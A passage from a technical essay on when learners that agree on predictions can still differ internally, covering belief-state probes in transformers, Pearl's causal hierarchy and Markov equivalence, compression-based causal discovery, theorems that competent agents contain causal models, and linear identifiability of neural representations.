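Accurate prediction does not require this linear arrangement. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It predicts the second source perfectly, but a linear probe cannot recover the belief states. The trained networks therefore have the arrangement because training tends to produce it.

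A successful linear probe also does not establish which generator a network has learned. For example, in the minimal generator that sometimes forces a 1, the special state has probability 0 after a 0 and 2/11 after a 1. In its mirror image, which is also minimal, these probabilities are reversed. The two special-state probabilities always sum to 2/11, so a linear probe that recovers one recovers the other equally well.

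Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. A model with a single quantum bit of memory can generate one of them. Another needs a more general kind of model, whose state is a vector that need not consist of probabilities. Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, developed activations that matched these compact models, while untrained networks fitted poorly. Although the networks ran on ordinary computers, their activations can represent such states directly because they are vectors of real numbers. The smallest model of a process therefore also depends on which kinds of model are allowed.

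*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moved the test closer to ordinary language by hiding an eight-state variable in the text and probing a student network for the belief states. R² was only about 0.08 higher than for a control network. The study attributes this difference to the student having learned how each state constrains the next.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models without further training. They gave each one sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. The researchers fitted probes on 1,000 later positions and tested them on 4,000 others. The best R² for each combination of source and language model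 ranged from 0.83 to 0.99.

These high values partly reflect how easily a probe can fit a small target in a large set of activations. For three of the four source families, probes also recovered belief states surprisingly well from sequences of independent letters. But for most sources the fit was better on genuine sequences, and the size of the advantage tended to follow the theory's predictions. In two families, the activations also contained more information about belief states than the next-letter forecasts could explain.

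Balcells and colleagues then changed the activations at the last ten positions to represent a different belief state. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the models' forecasts moved towards those the new belief state implied. Inserting random belief states did not have this effect. However, a belief state includes the information needed for the next forecast, and that part alone could have caused the shift. The experiments therefore do not show whether the models use the remaining information to predict later letters.

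## Two causal graphs for one set of correlations

Two learners may see every variable in a system, know the exact probability of each combination of values, and still disagree about which variables cause which. The coin and the urn produced a similar disagreement, which showed only when someone forced a result. Judea Pearl's theory of causal models formally defines that kind of interference, so we can work out which causal disagreements can remain when learners agree on probabilities.

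### Models and interventions

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model by four parts. The first two are background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and a probability distribution over them. The other two are the variables the model explains and a function for each that computes its value from background variables and other explained variables. The causal graph has an arrow from A to B whenever B's function uses A. The graphs here have no loops.

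The do-operator represents an intervention. do(X = x) replaces X's function with the constant x and leaves the other functions and the background probabilities unchanged. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y in the changed model, while P(Y | X = x) is its distribution among the cases where X happened to equal x. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, someone rolls two dice and announces their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1 and the difference is 0. But if someone announces a sum of 2 regardless of the roll, the dice are unaffected, and the difference is 0 with probability 1/6.

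An action can be associated with a better outcome even when it makes that outcome less likely overall. In another of their examples, a drug helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Only resistant patients show a certain symptom, and doctors mostly give the drug to patients who show it. About 74 per cent of treated patients survive, against 32 per cent of untreated ones. But 25 per cent would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40 per cent if nobody did.

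For a smaller case, suppose X is 1 half the time and Y equals X with probability 0.8. One learner thinks X causes Y, so that X is a fair coin and Y copies it with probability 0.8. The probability that both are 1 is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Another thinks Y is the fair coin and X copies it with probability 0.8, which gives 0.4 again. Both learners also give 0.4 to two 0s and 0.1 to each mismatch, so they have the same joint table. A third learner gets this table from a hidden fair coin that X always copies and Y copies with probability 0.8. The three differ about interventions:

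| Model | Probability that Y = 1 after do(X = 1) | Probability that X = 1 after do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A hidden coin causes both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Setting X to 1 can confirm or rule out the first model, but if Y stays at 0.5, telling the other two apart also requires setting Y.

### Which graphs fit the same correlations

With more variables, the data can reveal some of the arrows. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, call two graphs equivalent if each can produce, with suitable probabilities, every distribution the other can. Equivalent graphs imply the same conditional independences, facts of the form "once you know B, learning A doesn't help you predict C".

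Their test for equivalence uses only the arrows in the two graphs. Two variables are adjacent if an arrow joins them. An unshielded collider is a variable with arrows from two others that are not adjacent. Two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders.

Four graphs join A to B and B to C but leave A and C unjoined. The chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C have no collider, so they are equivalent. In each, A and C are generally correlated, and knowing B removes the correlation. Bayes' rule also converts one graph's probabilities into another's, since P(A)P(B|A) equals P(B)P(A|B). The remaining graph, A → B ← C, has an unshielded collider, so A and C are uncorrelated but generally become correlated once B is known. For example, if A and C are separate fair coins and B records whether they match, A alone carries no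 information about C, but A and B together determine it.

When all three pairs are adjacent, no collider is unshielded, so all six possible graphs are equivalent and the data can't narrow down the causal order. The 25 loop-free graphs on three variables fall into 11 equivalence classes.

Interventions divide these classes further. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) represents each intervention as an extra node with arrows to the variables it changes, and proves that the same test works on the enlarged graphs. If an intervention changes B, the new arrow into B forms an unshielded collider with the arrow from A in A → B → C, with the arrow from C in A ← B ← C, and with no arrow in the fork. A single intervention on B therefore distinguishes all three graphs. Only C responds in A → B → C, only A responds in A ← B ← C, and both respond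 in the fork.

To infer a graph from independences, a learner must also assume that none of them is a coincidence. If A raises C directly and lowers it by exactly the same amount through B, A and C look unrelated even though A affects C by both routes. Verma and Pearl cite an argument that such exact cancellations have probability zero if the strengths of the effects are independent of one another. They may be less rare in systems with feedback. A thermostat, for instance, works by cancelling the weather's effect on a room's temperature.

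Hidden variables allow still more graphs to imply the same independences. Verma and Pearl prove that for any graph with hidden variables and n observables, some graph with fewer than n² variables in total implies the same independences among the observables. A graph with at most 99 variables can therefore always explain the independences among ten observables, even if the true graph has more.

### What observations almost never settle

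Pearl sorts questions about a system into three layers. The lowest concerns what we can infer about one variable from observing another, the next concerns the effects of interventions, and the highest concerns counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened in a particular case if some variable had been different. Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem proves that for almost every structural causal model, the facts at one layer do not determine the facts at the layer above.

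For every causal model, one can build a rival that gives the same observations but different results under some intervention. If some variable in the true model affects another, the rival can use a single background variable to set all the values at once, so that none of those variables affects another. If no variable in the true model affects another, the rival can add an effect that never shows in the observations.

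For example, suppose treatment and recovery each have probability 1/2 and are statistically independent. They may have no causal connection, in which case treating everyone leaves recovery at 1/2. But perhaps each patient has two hidden random bits, receives treatment when the bits match, and recovers when the first bit is 1. Treatment would also cure patients whose first bit is 0 and second bit is 1, but they never receive it because their bits don't match. This would produce the same observations, but treating everyone would raise recovery to 3/4.

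"Almost every" matters only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals. It means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one. One exception is a model in which Y copies a fair coin X without error. Experiments then determine every counterfactual, but with any noise in the copying, they no longer do.

The running example has such noise. Let X be a treatment and Y recovery, and suppose two learners agree that X causes Y. One thinks that 80 per cent of patients recover only if treated and the other 20 per cent only if untreated. The other thinks that 60 per cent recover only if treated, 20 per cent recover anyway and 20 per cent never recover. Both expect 80 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated ones to recover, so they agree about every experiment. But they disagree about a treated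 patient who did not recover. The first learner is certain that this patient would have recovered without the treatment, and the second is certain that the patient would not have. No trial can decide between them, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, strengthen this part of the theorem. They prove that no statistical test could verify any assumption strong enough to let learners infer counterfactuals from experiments in general, even when the learners know the order in which the variables occur. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the hierarchy theorem to coarser models, which group detailed variables into broader ones. A coarser model that matches the detailed one on observations almost never has to match it on interventions.

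But the theorem covers every possible structural model, and learners usually consider far fewer. Ibeling and Icard point out that if all relations are linear, the noise does not follow a bell curve, and no hidden variable affects two observed ones, then observations alone determine the whole model. Two learners who share these assumptions will agree about interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues present their theorem as a reason to state assumptions, and in much of their work they derive the effects of interventions from observations and a partly known graph.

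### Choosing a direction by compression

A preference for short descriptions might supply the missing assumption. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) starts with single objects instead of probabilities. Under this condition, once a learner has the shortest description of an object's direct causes, only the object's own effects can help compress it further. Long identical passages in two texts therefore suggest that one author copied the other or both used the same source. But if two people each write down the first 1,000 binary digits of π, the match is weak evidence of contact, because a short program prints those digits.

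A related postulate by Lemeire and Dirkx applies to probability distributions. A causal graph splits the joint distribution into factors, one for each variable given its direct causes. Under the postulate, if the graph is the true one, the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of the shortest descriptions of these factors, one after another. The factors of a wrong graph can share information, and describing them separately then takes more bits than describing them together.

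Janzing and Schölkopf illustrate this with a variable X that is −1 or 1 with equal probability and a variable Y that, given X, follows a bell curve with centre μ + λX and standard deviation σ. If X causes Y, the distribution of X takes almost no bits to describe, and Y given X takes three numbers, μ, λ and σ. If Y causes X, the distribution of Y has two humps and already takes all three numbers. Describing X given Y then takes two more, μ and λ/σ², because the probability that X is 1 rises with Y along an S-shaped curve that depends on them. At 20 bits per number, the total is 60 bits when X is the cause and 100 when Y is. The extra 40 bits reflect a coincidence, since a slightly different S-curve would not have split the two humps into two bell curves. A learner can reject Y as the cause on this ground alone. If both directions contain such coincidences, Janzing and Schölkopf suspect another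 explanation, such as a hidden common cause.

The argument assumes that the process that sets the cause has nothing in common with the mechanism that produces the effect. Janzing and Schölkopf treat this as a first principle because deriving it from their Markov condition would be circular. The assumption is doubtful when people or animals choose the causes. A doctor who knows how a drug works sets the dose accordingly, so the distribution of doses carries information about the drug's effects. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, note that assuming independent mechanisms amounts to assuming that no agents helped produce the data.

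The choice of machine also matters, because all these equalities hold only up to constants that depend on it. Each direction has two factors to describe, so with the emulators of 300 and 500 bits used earlier, a change of machine could shift the difference between the directions by up to 1,600 bits. That could easily reverse a 40-bit advantage. Janzing and Schölkopf also prove that, apart from a constant, neither direction can take more than twice as many bits as the other. The difference can therefore exceed 1,600 bits only when the shorter description is at least about 1,600 bits long. Learners on different machines can be sure of reaching the same direction only when the mechanisms are complicated, not when a few short numbers describe them.

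When a mechanism is complicated, very little data can be enough to tell cause from effect clearly. In one example, a source sends the same long random string twice, and a machine cuts a stretch of digits off the end the first time and off the beginning the second time. The first input and the second output then share the end of the string, which the first output lacks. This couldn't happen if the outputs were the causes, because the first input could then share with the second output only what the first output contains. If the missing end is a million digits long, the overlap is larger than even the higher estimates of emulation constants for real languages, so a change of language can't hide it.

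For the original X and Y, by contrast, compression gives no reason to choose either direction. Whichever variable comes first, the description consists of a fair coin and a copying probability of 0.8, so both directions have the same length. Probabilities with many digits don't help to choose a direction either. Janzing and Schölkopf remark that it would be artificial to call a coin complex because its bias is a long number, and they suggest describing probabilities only to a limited accuracy, which makes all the descriptions short for binary variables.

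Practical methods restrict the form of the mechanism instead of measuring program length. Additive-noise methods assume that the effect is a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. Suppose X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and Y is X plus either 0 or 1, also with equal probability. The noise, Y − X, has the same distribution for every value of X. If Y is treated as the cause instead, the noise depends on Y, because X must be 0 when Y is 0 but can be 0 or 1 when Y is 1. The model therefore fits only with X as the cause. If the relation is linear and both the cause and the noise are normally distributed, the model fits equally well in both directions, so the linear version needs non-normal noise.

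*Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) uses the algorithmic approach to justify these methods and calls their early results on real data "quite encouraging". Those results are some evidence that real mechanisms often have this form. But a learner who thinks Y causes X can always reproduce the same table with noise that varies with Y, so we cannot test the assumption by comparing forecasts. We can learn how often it holds only from pairs whose direction is already known from experiments or from their order in time.

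### What good decisions under intervention reveal

Two learners may also have to act in changed conditions, which requires more than forecasting. Suppose an agent bets on whether Y will be 1 without seeing X or Y. Before each bet, someone sets X to 1 with probability q and otherwise sets Y to 0. The agent knows q but not which variable was set.

If X causes Y, the probability that Y is 1 is 0.8q, so the best bet changes from 0 to 1 when q passes 0.625. If Y causes X, the probability is q/2, so 0 is the better bet for every q below 1. Someone who sees the value of q at which the agent's bets change can therefore calculate what probability those bets imply for Y = 1 after do(X = 1), without asking the agent anything or looking inside it.

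Richens and Everitt prove a general theorem by repeating this trick. The theorem covers an agent that makes one decision and has a known payoff. The environment can undergo any local intervention, which changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, or any random mixture of such interventions. If the agent decides optimally under all of them, its decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable upstream of the payoff. If it loses at most a small amount δ of expected payoff, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may omit some weak arrows and has errors that shrink to zero in proportion to δ. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these interventions.

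The theorem holds for almost all environments, meaning, as before, that the exceptions have measure zero. One exception is an environment with a variable that changes only the payoff's spread and not its average, because an agent that maximises the average has no reason to respond to that variable.

This is a strong result for agreement between learners. If two agents with the same payoff both lose little under all these interventions, their causal models must both be close to the true one, and so to each other. The result also fits with the hierarchy theorem, because an agent's decisions under interventions contain information that passive observations lack. A sceptic can object that the premise therefore contains most of the conclusion. Richens and Everitt reply that it is surprising how little one needs to see, since the way a single decision responds to interventions reveals causal relations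 even among variables the agent never observes.

The premise is still demanding, because the agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, though it may know which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt do not claim that ordinary training produces such agents. They expect agents that cope with a narrower range of interventions to have learned part of the causal model. Two learners who have only the joint table of X and Y cannot tell which prediction is right after someone sets X, so if they guess different causal directions, at least one will do badly.

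The original theorem also excludes tasks in which the agent's decision affects the payoff by changing the environment, as when a robot moves an object. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version that covers these tasks and tests a method for extracting the causal model from such agents.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of shifting its environment. The agent sees the full state of a finite environment with fixed rules, where every state can be reached from every other. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps. An observer who offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals learns from its policy which one it treats as easier, and with enough of these choices can infer the probability that an action leads from one state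 to another.

Suppose the agent is always at least half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. If it can handle goals of 101 steps, the bound fixes a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. If it can handle 10,001 steps, the bound tightens to 0.01. Rare events are harder to recover. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound at 101 steps is about 0.006, so the agent need not have learned that the transition happens at all. If an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its policy gives no useful bound on transition probabilities, even if the policy is optimal. Two such agents could behave identically while holding quite different beliefs about what their actions do.

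*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random, although random choices make the recovered model less accurate. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy reveals n log m bits about a world with n states and m actions in each, or 200 bits for 100 states with four actions each.

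None of these theorems describes an agent's internals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that the causal model follows from the agent's competent behaviour, even if nothing inside the agent represents it. Extracting the model also takes unlimited exact queries, and whoever does it must know the payoff and choose which variables to intervene on. Two agents that pass every such test agree about the effects of changing those variables, but they may compute their decisions from entirely different internal quantities.

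## Two neural models with the same output probabilities

A neural network computes its forecasts from lists of internal numbers, called representations, that work as latent variables. If two networks give the same probabilities, how much their representations can differ depends on how the networks use them. In models that generate data from latent variables, one network's variables can be thorough mixtures of the other's. In most classifiers and language models, the last layer's representations can usually differ only by a linear map. This guarantee requires the probabilities to be exactly equal, and it can fail completely when they are only close.

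### Rotating two latent variables

Suppose a model draws rectangles from two latent variables, width and height. Each is measured as a deviation from its average, and the two follow independent Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 1. A decoder, the function that turns latent variables into observables, then produces the picture. A second model uses size and elongation instead:

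size = (width + height)/√2, elongation = (width − height)/√2.

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians a and b is exp(−(a² + b²)/2)/(2π), which depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation doesn't change distances. Size and elongation are therefore independent standard Gaussians too. If the second model's decoder reverses the rotation before drawing, each picture has the same probability under both models.

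A rectangle with width 2 and height 0 has size 1.41 and elongation 1.41. The models can be translated into each other exactly, but they differ in which quantities vary separately. Raising the width by 1 leaves the height unchanged, while raising the size by 1 with elongation fixed increases both width and height by 0.71.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe this as an old statistical problem called factor rotation. They explain it partly by counting. A linear decoder from two latent variables to two observables has four entries, but a zero-mean Gaussian distribution over the observables has only three distinct variances and covariances. The distribution doesn't determine the angle of rotation, so the decoder, like the two probabilities in the seed example, is not identifiable. A looser notion, identifiability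 up to a transformation, means that the distribution fixes everything except a stated kind of change, such as relabelling.

With a linear decoder, the problem disappears if at most one latent variable is Gaussian. Suppose width and height are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Size can then reach 1.41 only if both equal 1, which makes elongation 0. Size and elongation are therefore dependent, so a learner who requires independent latent variables can reject them. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) cites the general result that, under these conditions, the distribution determines the latent variables up to their order and scale.

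### Nonlinear decoders

Neural decoders are nonlinear, so the problem returns for every distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that without limits on the decoder there is always "an infinity of solutions". The Darmois construction is a standard way to produce one, and *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) defines it for any number of observables. With two observables, the first latent variable is the rank of the first observable, meaning the probability of a smaller value. The second latent variable is the rank of the second observable among cases with the same value of the first observable. This second rank is spread evenly from 0 to 1 whatever the first rank is, so the two latent variables are independent.

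The result depends on which observable comes first. Let x₁ = a and x₂ = a + b, where a and b are independent standard Gaussians. Starting with x₁ gives the ranks of a and b. Starting with x₂ gives the ranks of (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, the same 45-degree rotation as before. Two learners could follow the same recipe in different orders and end up with different pairs of latent variables, where the variables in each pair are independent of each other and sufficient to reproduce the data.

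Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that every model with two or more independent continuous latent variables has infinitely many equivalents in which each new variable depends on all the old ones. One way to build an equivalent is to convert each latent variable to a standard Gaussian through its rank, rotate, and convert back. For two evenly spread variables, the values 0.9 and 0.5 become 1.28 and 0, then 0.91 and 0.91 after the rotation, and finally 0.82 and 0.82. The new variables are again independent and evenly spread. This is consistent with the result for linear decoders, because only a nonlinear decoder can undo these steps.

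Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to give each factor, such as shape or position, its own latent variable. How well a model separated the factors depended more on the random starting point and the settings than on the method, and they found no reliable way to identify the best models without knowing the true factors. They note that the theorem covers arbitrary generating processes, so suitable assumptions about real data could still help.

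### Assumptions that restore agreement

One such assumption uses an auxiliary variable, an extra observed variable that changes how the latent variables are distributed. Suppose the rectangles come from two machines and the learners see which machine made each one. On machine A, width and height both have variance 1. On machine B, width has variance 4 and height has variance 1. Size and elongation then each have variance 2.5 on machine B, with a covariance of 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. A learner who requires the latent variables to be independent within each machine's output must reject size and elongation. If machine B had doubled both variances instead, the rotation would still work, so the auxiliary variable has to affect the latent variables differently from each other.

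*Probing the Robustness* lists time stamps, class labels and the environment in which the data arose as possible auxiliary variables. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) shows that earlier deep latent-variable models were not identifiable because their distributions over latent variables did not depend on an auxiliary variable. With a nonlinear decoder, the auxiliary variable usually has to vary more than in the two-machine example. According to *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), most theorems then determine the latent variables except for their order and a separate invertible transformation of each. Two learners would agree that width is one of the factors, but one might record the width and the other its cube.

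That paper also reaches such a result without auxiliary variables, by assuming that latent variables influence observables sparsely. If the observables are the lengths of a horizontal and a vertical edge, width and height each affect only one, while size and elongation each affect both. Under further conditions, only linear changes to each variable remain possible.

Interventions can also make the latent variables identifiable. If machine B is machine A with only the process that sets the width changed, the machine's label indicates an intervention on one latent variable. If the decoder is also linear, the learners can recover width and height up to order, sign and scale.

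All these results hold only if the learners share the assumption. A learner who allows size and elongation to be correlated on machine B can keep them as the basic quantities, and no further pictures will provide evidence against that choice.

### Classifiers and next-word predictors

A classifier or language model doesn't have to explain where its inputs come from. It only gives probabilities for an output y, such as a label or the next word, given an input x. Most such networks end in the same way. They compute an input vector f(x) of M numbers, hold an output vector g(y) for each possible output, and set

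p(y|x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the sum runs over all outputs y′.

The probabilities depend only on these products. If A is an invertible matrix, replacing f with Af and g with (Aᵀ)⁻¹g leaves every product unchanged, because

(Af) · ((Aᵀ)⁻¹g) = fᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹g = f · g.

For a two-dimensional example, use powers of 2 instead of e to keep the numbers round. The original model has output vectors (0, 0) for "cat", (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "fish". A sheared model adds the second entry of each input vector to the first. To compensate, its output vectors are (0, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 1). Three texts, P, Q and R, then have these vectors and probabilities:

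| Text | Input vector, original model | Input vector, sheared model | "cat" | "dog" | "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Q | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| R | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

In the original model, P is closer to R than to Q, with distances of 1 and 1.41. The sheared model swaps these distances, so P is closer to Q. A researcher who used distance to decide which texts are similar would get opposite answers from the two models, even though their predictions are identical.

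*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved that if two models give the same probabilities, then under a condition called diversity, one model's input vectors are a fixed invertible matrix times the other's. Dividing the probability of "dog" by that of "cat" cancels the sum in the formula, and the logarithm of the ratio is f(x) · (g(dog) − g(cat)). The two models must therefore agree on this product for every text and every pair of outputs. Each pair gives one linear equation for the M entries of f(x), so M independent equations determine f(x) completely, and solving them gives the matrix.

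The diversity condition requires M pairs of outputs whose differences are linearly independent in both models. Later versions of the theorem require this of only one model, but that model's input vectors must also span all M dimensions. A model needs at least M + 1 possible outputs to meet the condition. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has more than enough outputs, with about 50,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and vectors with at most a few thousand entries. A classifier with ten labels can meet the condition only if its vectors have nine entries or fewer.

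When the diversity condition holds, if a linear formula can extract something from one model's input vectors, a different linear formula can extract it from the other's. Relations between output vectors can also hold in both models. In many language models, for example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that this requires the log-odds between "easy" and "easiest" to be the same multiple of the log-odds between "lucky" and "luckiest" for every text. Because this requirement concerns only the probabilities, the steps are parallel either in all equivalent models that meet the diversity condition or in none.

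The theorem covers only the last layer. Two networks can compute the same f(x) in different ways. In the simplest case, they differ only in that two neurons have been swapped along with their connections. Consistent with this, Roeder and colleagues found that the last layers of four GPT-2 models were more linearly related than the earlier ones.

### When part of a representation has no effect

Marconato and colleagues also worked out what still holds without the diversity condition. In their counterexample, three tokens have the output vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first entry of the input vector f(x) adds the same amount to its dot product with each output vector, so it cancels when the model computes probabilities. A second model can add a wave to that entry without changing the probabilities, but no linear map then connects the two models' input vectors.

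This entry could just as well hold the text's length in one model and the text's language in another. A linear probe would find the length in the first model but might not find it in the second, and this difference would not affect either model's predictions.

Marconato and colleagues' general theorem separates the parts of the vectors that affect the products from the parts that don't. Two models give the same probabilities if and only if compatible invertible linear maps connect their relevant parts. The other parts can differ in any way. The theorem also applies when one model's vectors have 768 entries and the other's have 1,600, since only the relevant parts must have the same number of dimensions. Marconato and colleagues call that number of dimensions the effective complexity, and it depends only on the probabilities.

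They use the theorem to determine which findings about one model must also hold for equivalent models. For example, a linear formula applied to a text's vector may predict whether the model would answer "yes" or "no" if someone appended the question "Is the text written in English?" Such a formula exists when a linear map plus a constant turns the text's vector into the relevant part of the vector for the text with the question. If that relation involves only the parts of the vectors that affect predictions, it holds in all equivalent models or in none.

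But researchers also see regularities that this theorem does not guarantee. They often find parallel steps when they plot whole vectors along the directions in which the vectors vary most. Large differences in the parts of the vectors that have no effect would hide this pattern, so those parts must be small in these models. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the models may happen to satisfy diversity, or that the architecture or the training method favours some equivalent models over others. In either case, something other than the forecasts explains part of the regularity.

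### Models that almost agree

Separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same output probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked whether models with nearly equal probabilities also have nearly equivalent representations. They started with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p(y|x)/p′(y|x)) when the outputs follow p. It measures how much worse the forecasts of p′ score than those of p when p is correct, and standard training in effect minimises it.

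They proved that the KL divergence can be as small as one likes even when no linear map connects the two models' input vectors. An example with four labels shows how. In the first model, the output vectors for "cat", "dog", "fish" and "bird" point in the four compass directions, in that order, and each has length ρ. Every picture's input vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as the output vector for its correct label. A second model swaps the output vectors for "dog" and "fish", along with the input vectors for their pictures, so that "cat" is opposite "dog" instead of "fish".

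For a picture of a cat, the product is ρ for "cat", 0 for the two neighbouring labels and −ρ for the opposite one. With ρ = 3, both models give "cat" a probability of 0.91. The original model gives "dog" 0.045 and "fish" 0.002, and the rival swaps these two values. The KL divergence between the models is about 0.13. With ρ = 10, both models give "cat" a probability above 0.9999, and the divergence falls to about 0.0005.

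The rival model has the same input vectors as the original. In the original model, the vectors for cats and fish point in opposite directions and add up to zero. Any linear map would keep their sum at zero, but in the rival model the two vectors are at right angles, so no linear map takes the original vectors to the rival ones.

The models disagree about the ratio between the probabilities of two unlikely labels. For a cat picture with ρ = 10, the original model assigns "dog" about 22,000 times the probability of "fish", and the rival reverses that ratio. The KL divergence weights each logarithm by the probability of the label, so this disagreement adds very little to it. Roeder and colleagues' proof, by contrast, uses the log-odds between labels regardless of how likely they are.

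A simulation by Nielsen and colleagues shows the same pattern. They measured linear similarity by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear map turns one set of vectors into the other and 0 if the sets have no linear relation. As they lengthened the output vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the correlation never rose above 0.001. Their proof also implies that, on data with one correct label per input, two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training score and still have dissimilar representations.

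They looked for the effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using vectors with two entries. One network placed the trucks between the cars and the ships, and another placed them between the cars and the horses. The networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55, so equally good networks can arrange their classes differently. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which is not small, so the pair doesn't show that training produces the near-identical forecasts of the theorem.

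To get a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues defined another distance between the models' probabilities. For each label, it takes the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, scaled by how much each model's log-odds vary, and measures how much that difference varies across inputs. For each of a set of inputs, it also measures how much the difference varies across labels. The largest variation mostly determines the distance. Under conditions somewhat stronger than diversity, if the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between representations is below 2Mε, where a dissimilarity of 1 means no similarity.

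This bound is useful only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for vectors with two entries and about 0.00065 for vectors with 768. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, so the theorem gives no information about it. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks tended to be closer to each other by this measure and to have more similar representations, even where the bound was too loose to explain the similarity.

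### A distance that counts unlikely outputs

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a simpler distance with a guarantee. The logits are the products f(x) · g(y), shifted so that they average zero over the outputs, and the logit distance is the root mean square of the difference between two models' lists of logits. If d is this distance, m is the number of entries in each vector, and v is the variance of the logits along the weakest direction that the model uses, then

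mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mv).

In the example with four labels, d is ρ√2, so it grows from 4.2 to 14.1 as ρ goes from 3 to 10, even though the KL divergence shrinks. The variance v is ρ², which makes the lower bound exactly 0 for every ρ. The theorem therefore guarantees no similarity between these models, however closely their probabilities match.

A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance d if both models always give every output a probability of at least τ, for some τ below 1/3. d² is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. But τ cannot exceed one divided by the number of outputs. With 50,000 tokens, the multiplier is therefore at least 23 million, so guaranteeing that d² is below 1 requires a divergence below about 0.00000004. Language models give many tokens probabilities far lower than 1/50,000, so the divergence would have to be even smaller.

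Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference on distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teachers classified pictures of birds into 33 classes, and the researchers had also trained them to represent attributes such as crest colour in a form that a linear probe could read. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher, and others minimised one of two versions of the logit distance:

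| Network | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy of a linear probe for attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Random guessing would identify 3 per cent of the attributes, so the students trained on KL divergence had lost nearly all of this linear information while classifying birds slightly better than their teachers. The experiment shows that a common training method can fail to pass on a teacher's representations. It isn't a clean test of the theory, though, because it doesn't compare students whose forecasts are equally close to the teacher's in KL divergence. On this data set, the students trained on logits also ended up with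 a smaller KL divergence from the teacher.

Matching the logits also has a drawback, because it makes the student copy the teacher's odds between very unlikely outputs, which Nielsen and colleagues say may be noise. They also note that other researchers have observed linear similarity between networks after ordinary training, which in effect minimises KL divergence. Since the bound for that divergence is far too weak to explain the similarity, they suspect other causes, such as what happens early in training.

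## Trained networks that predict alike

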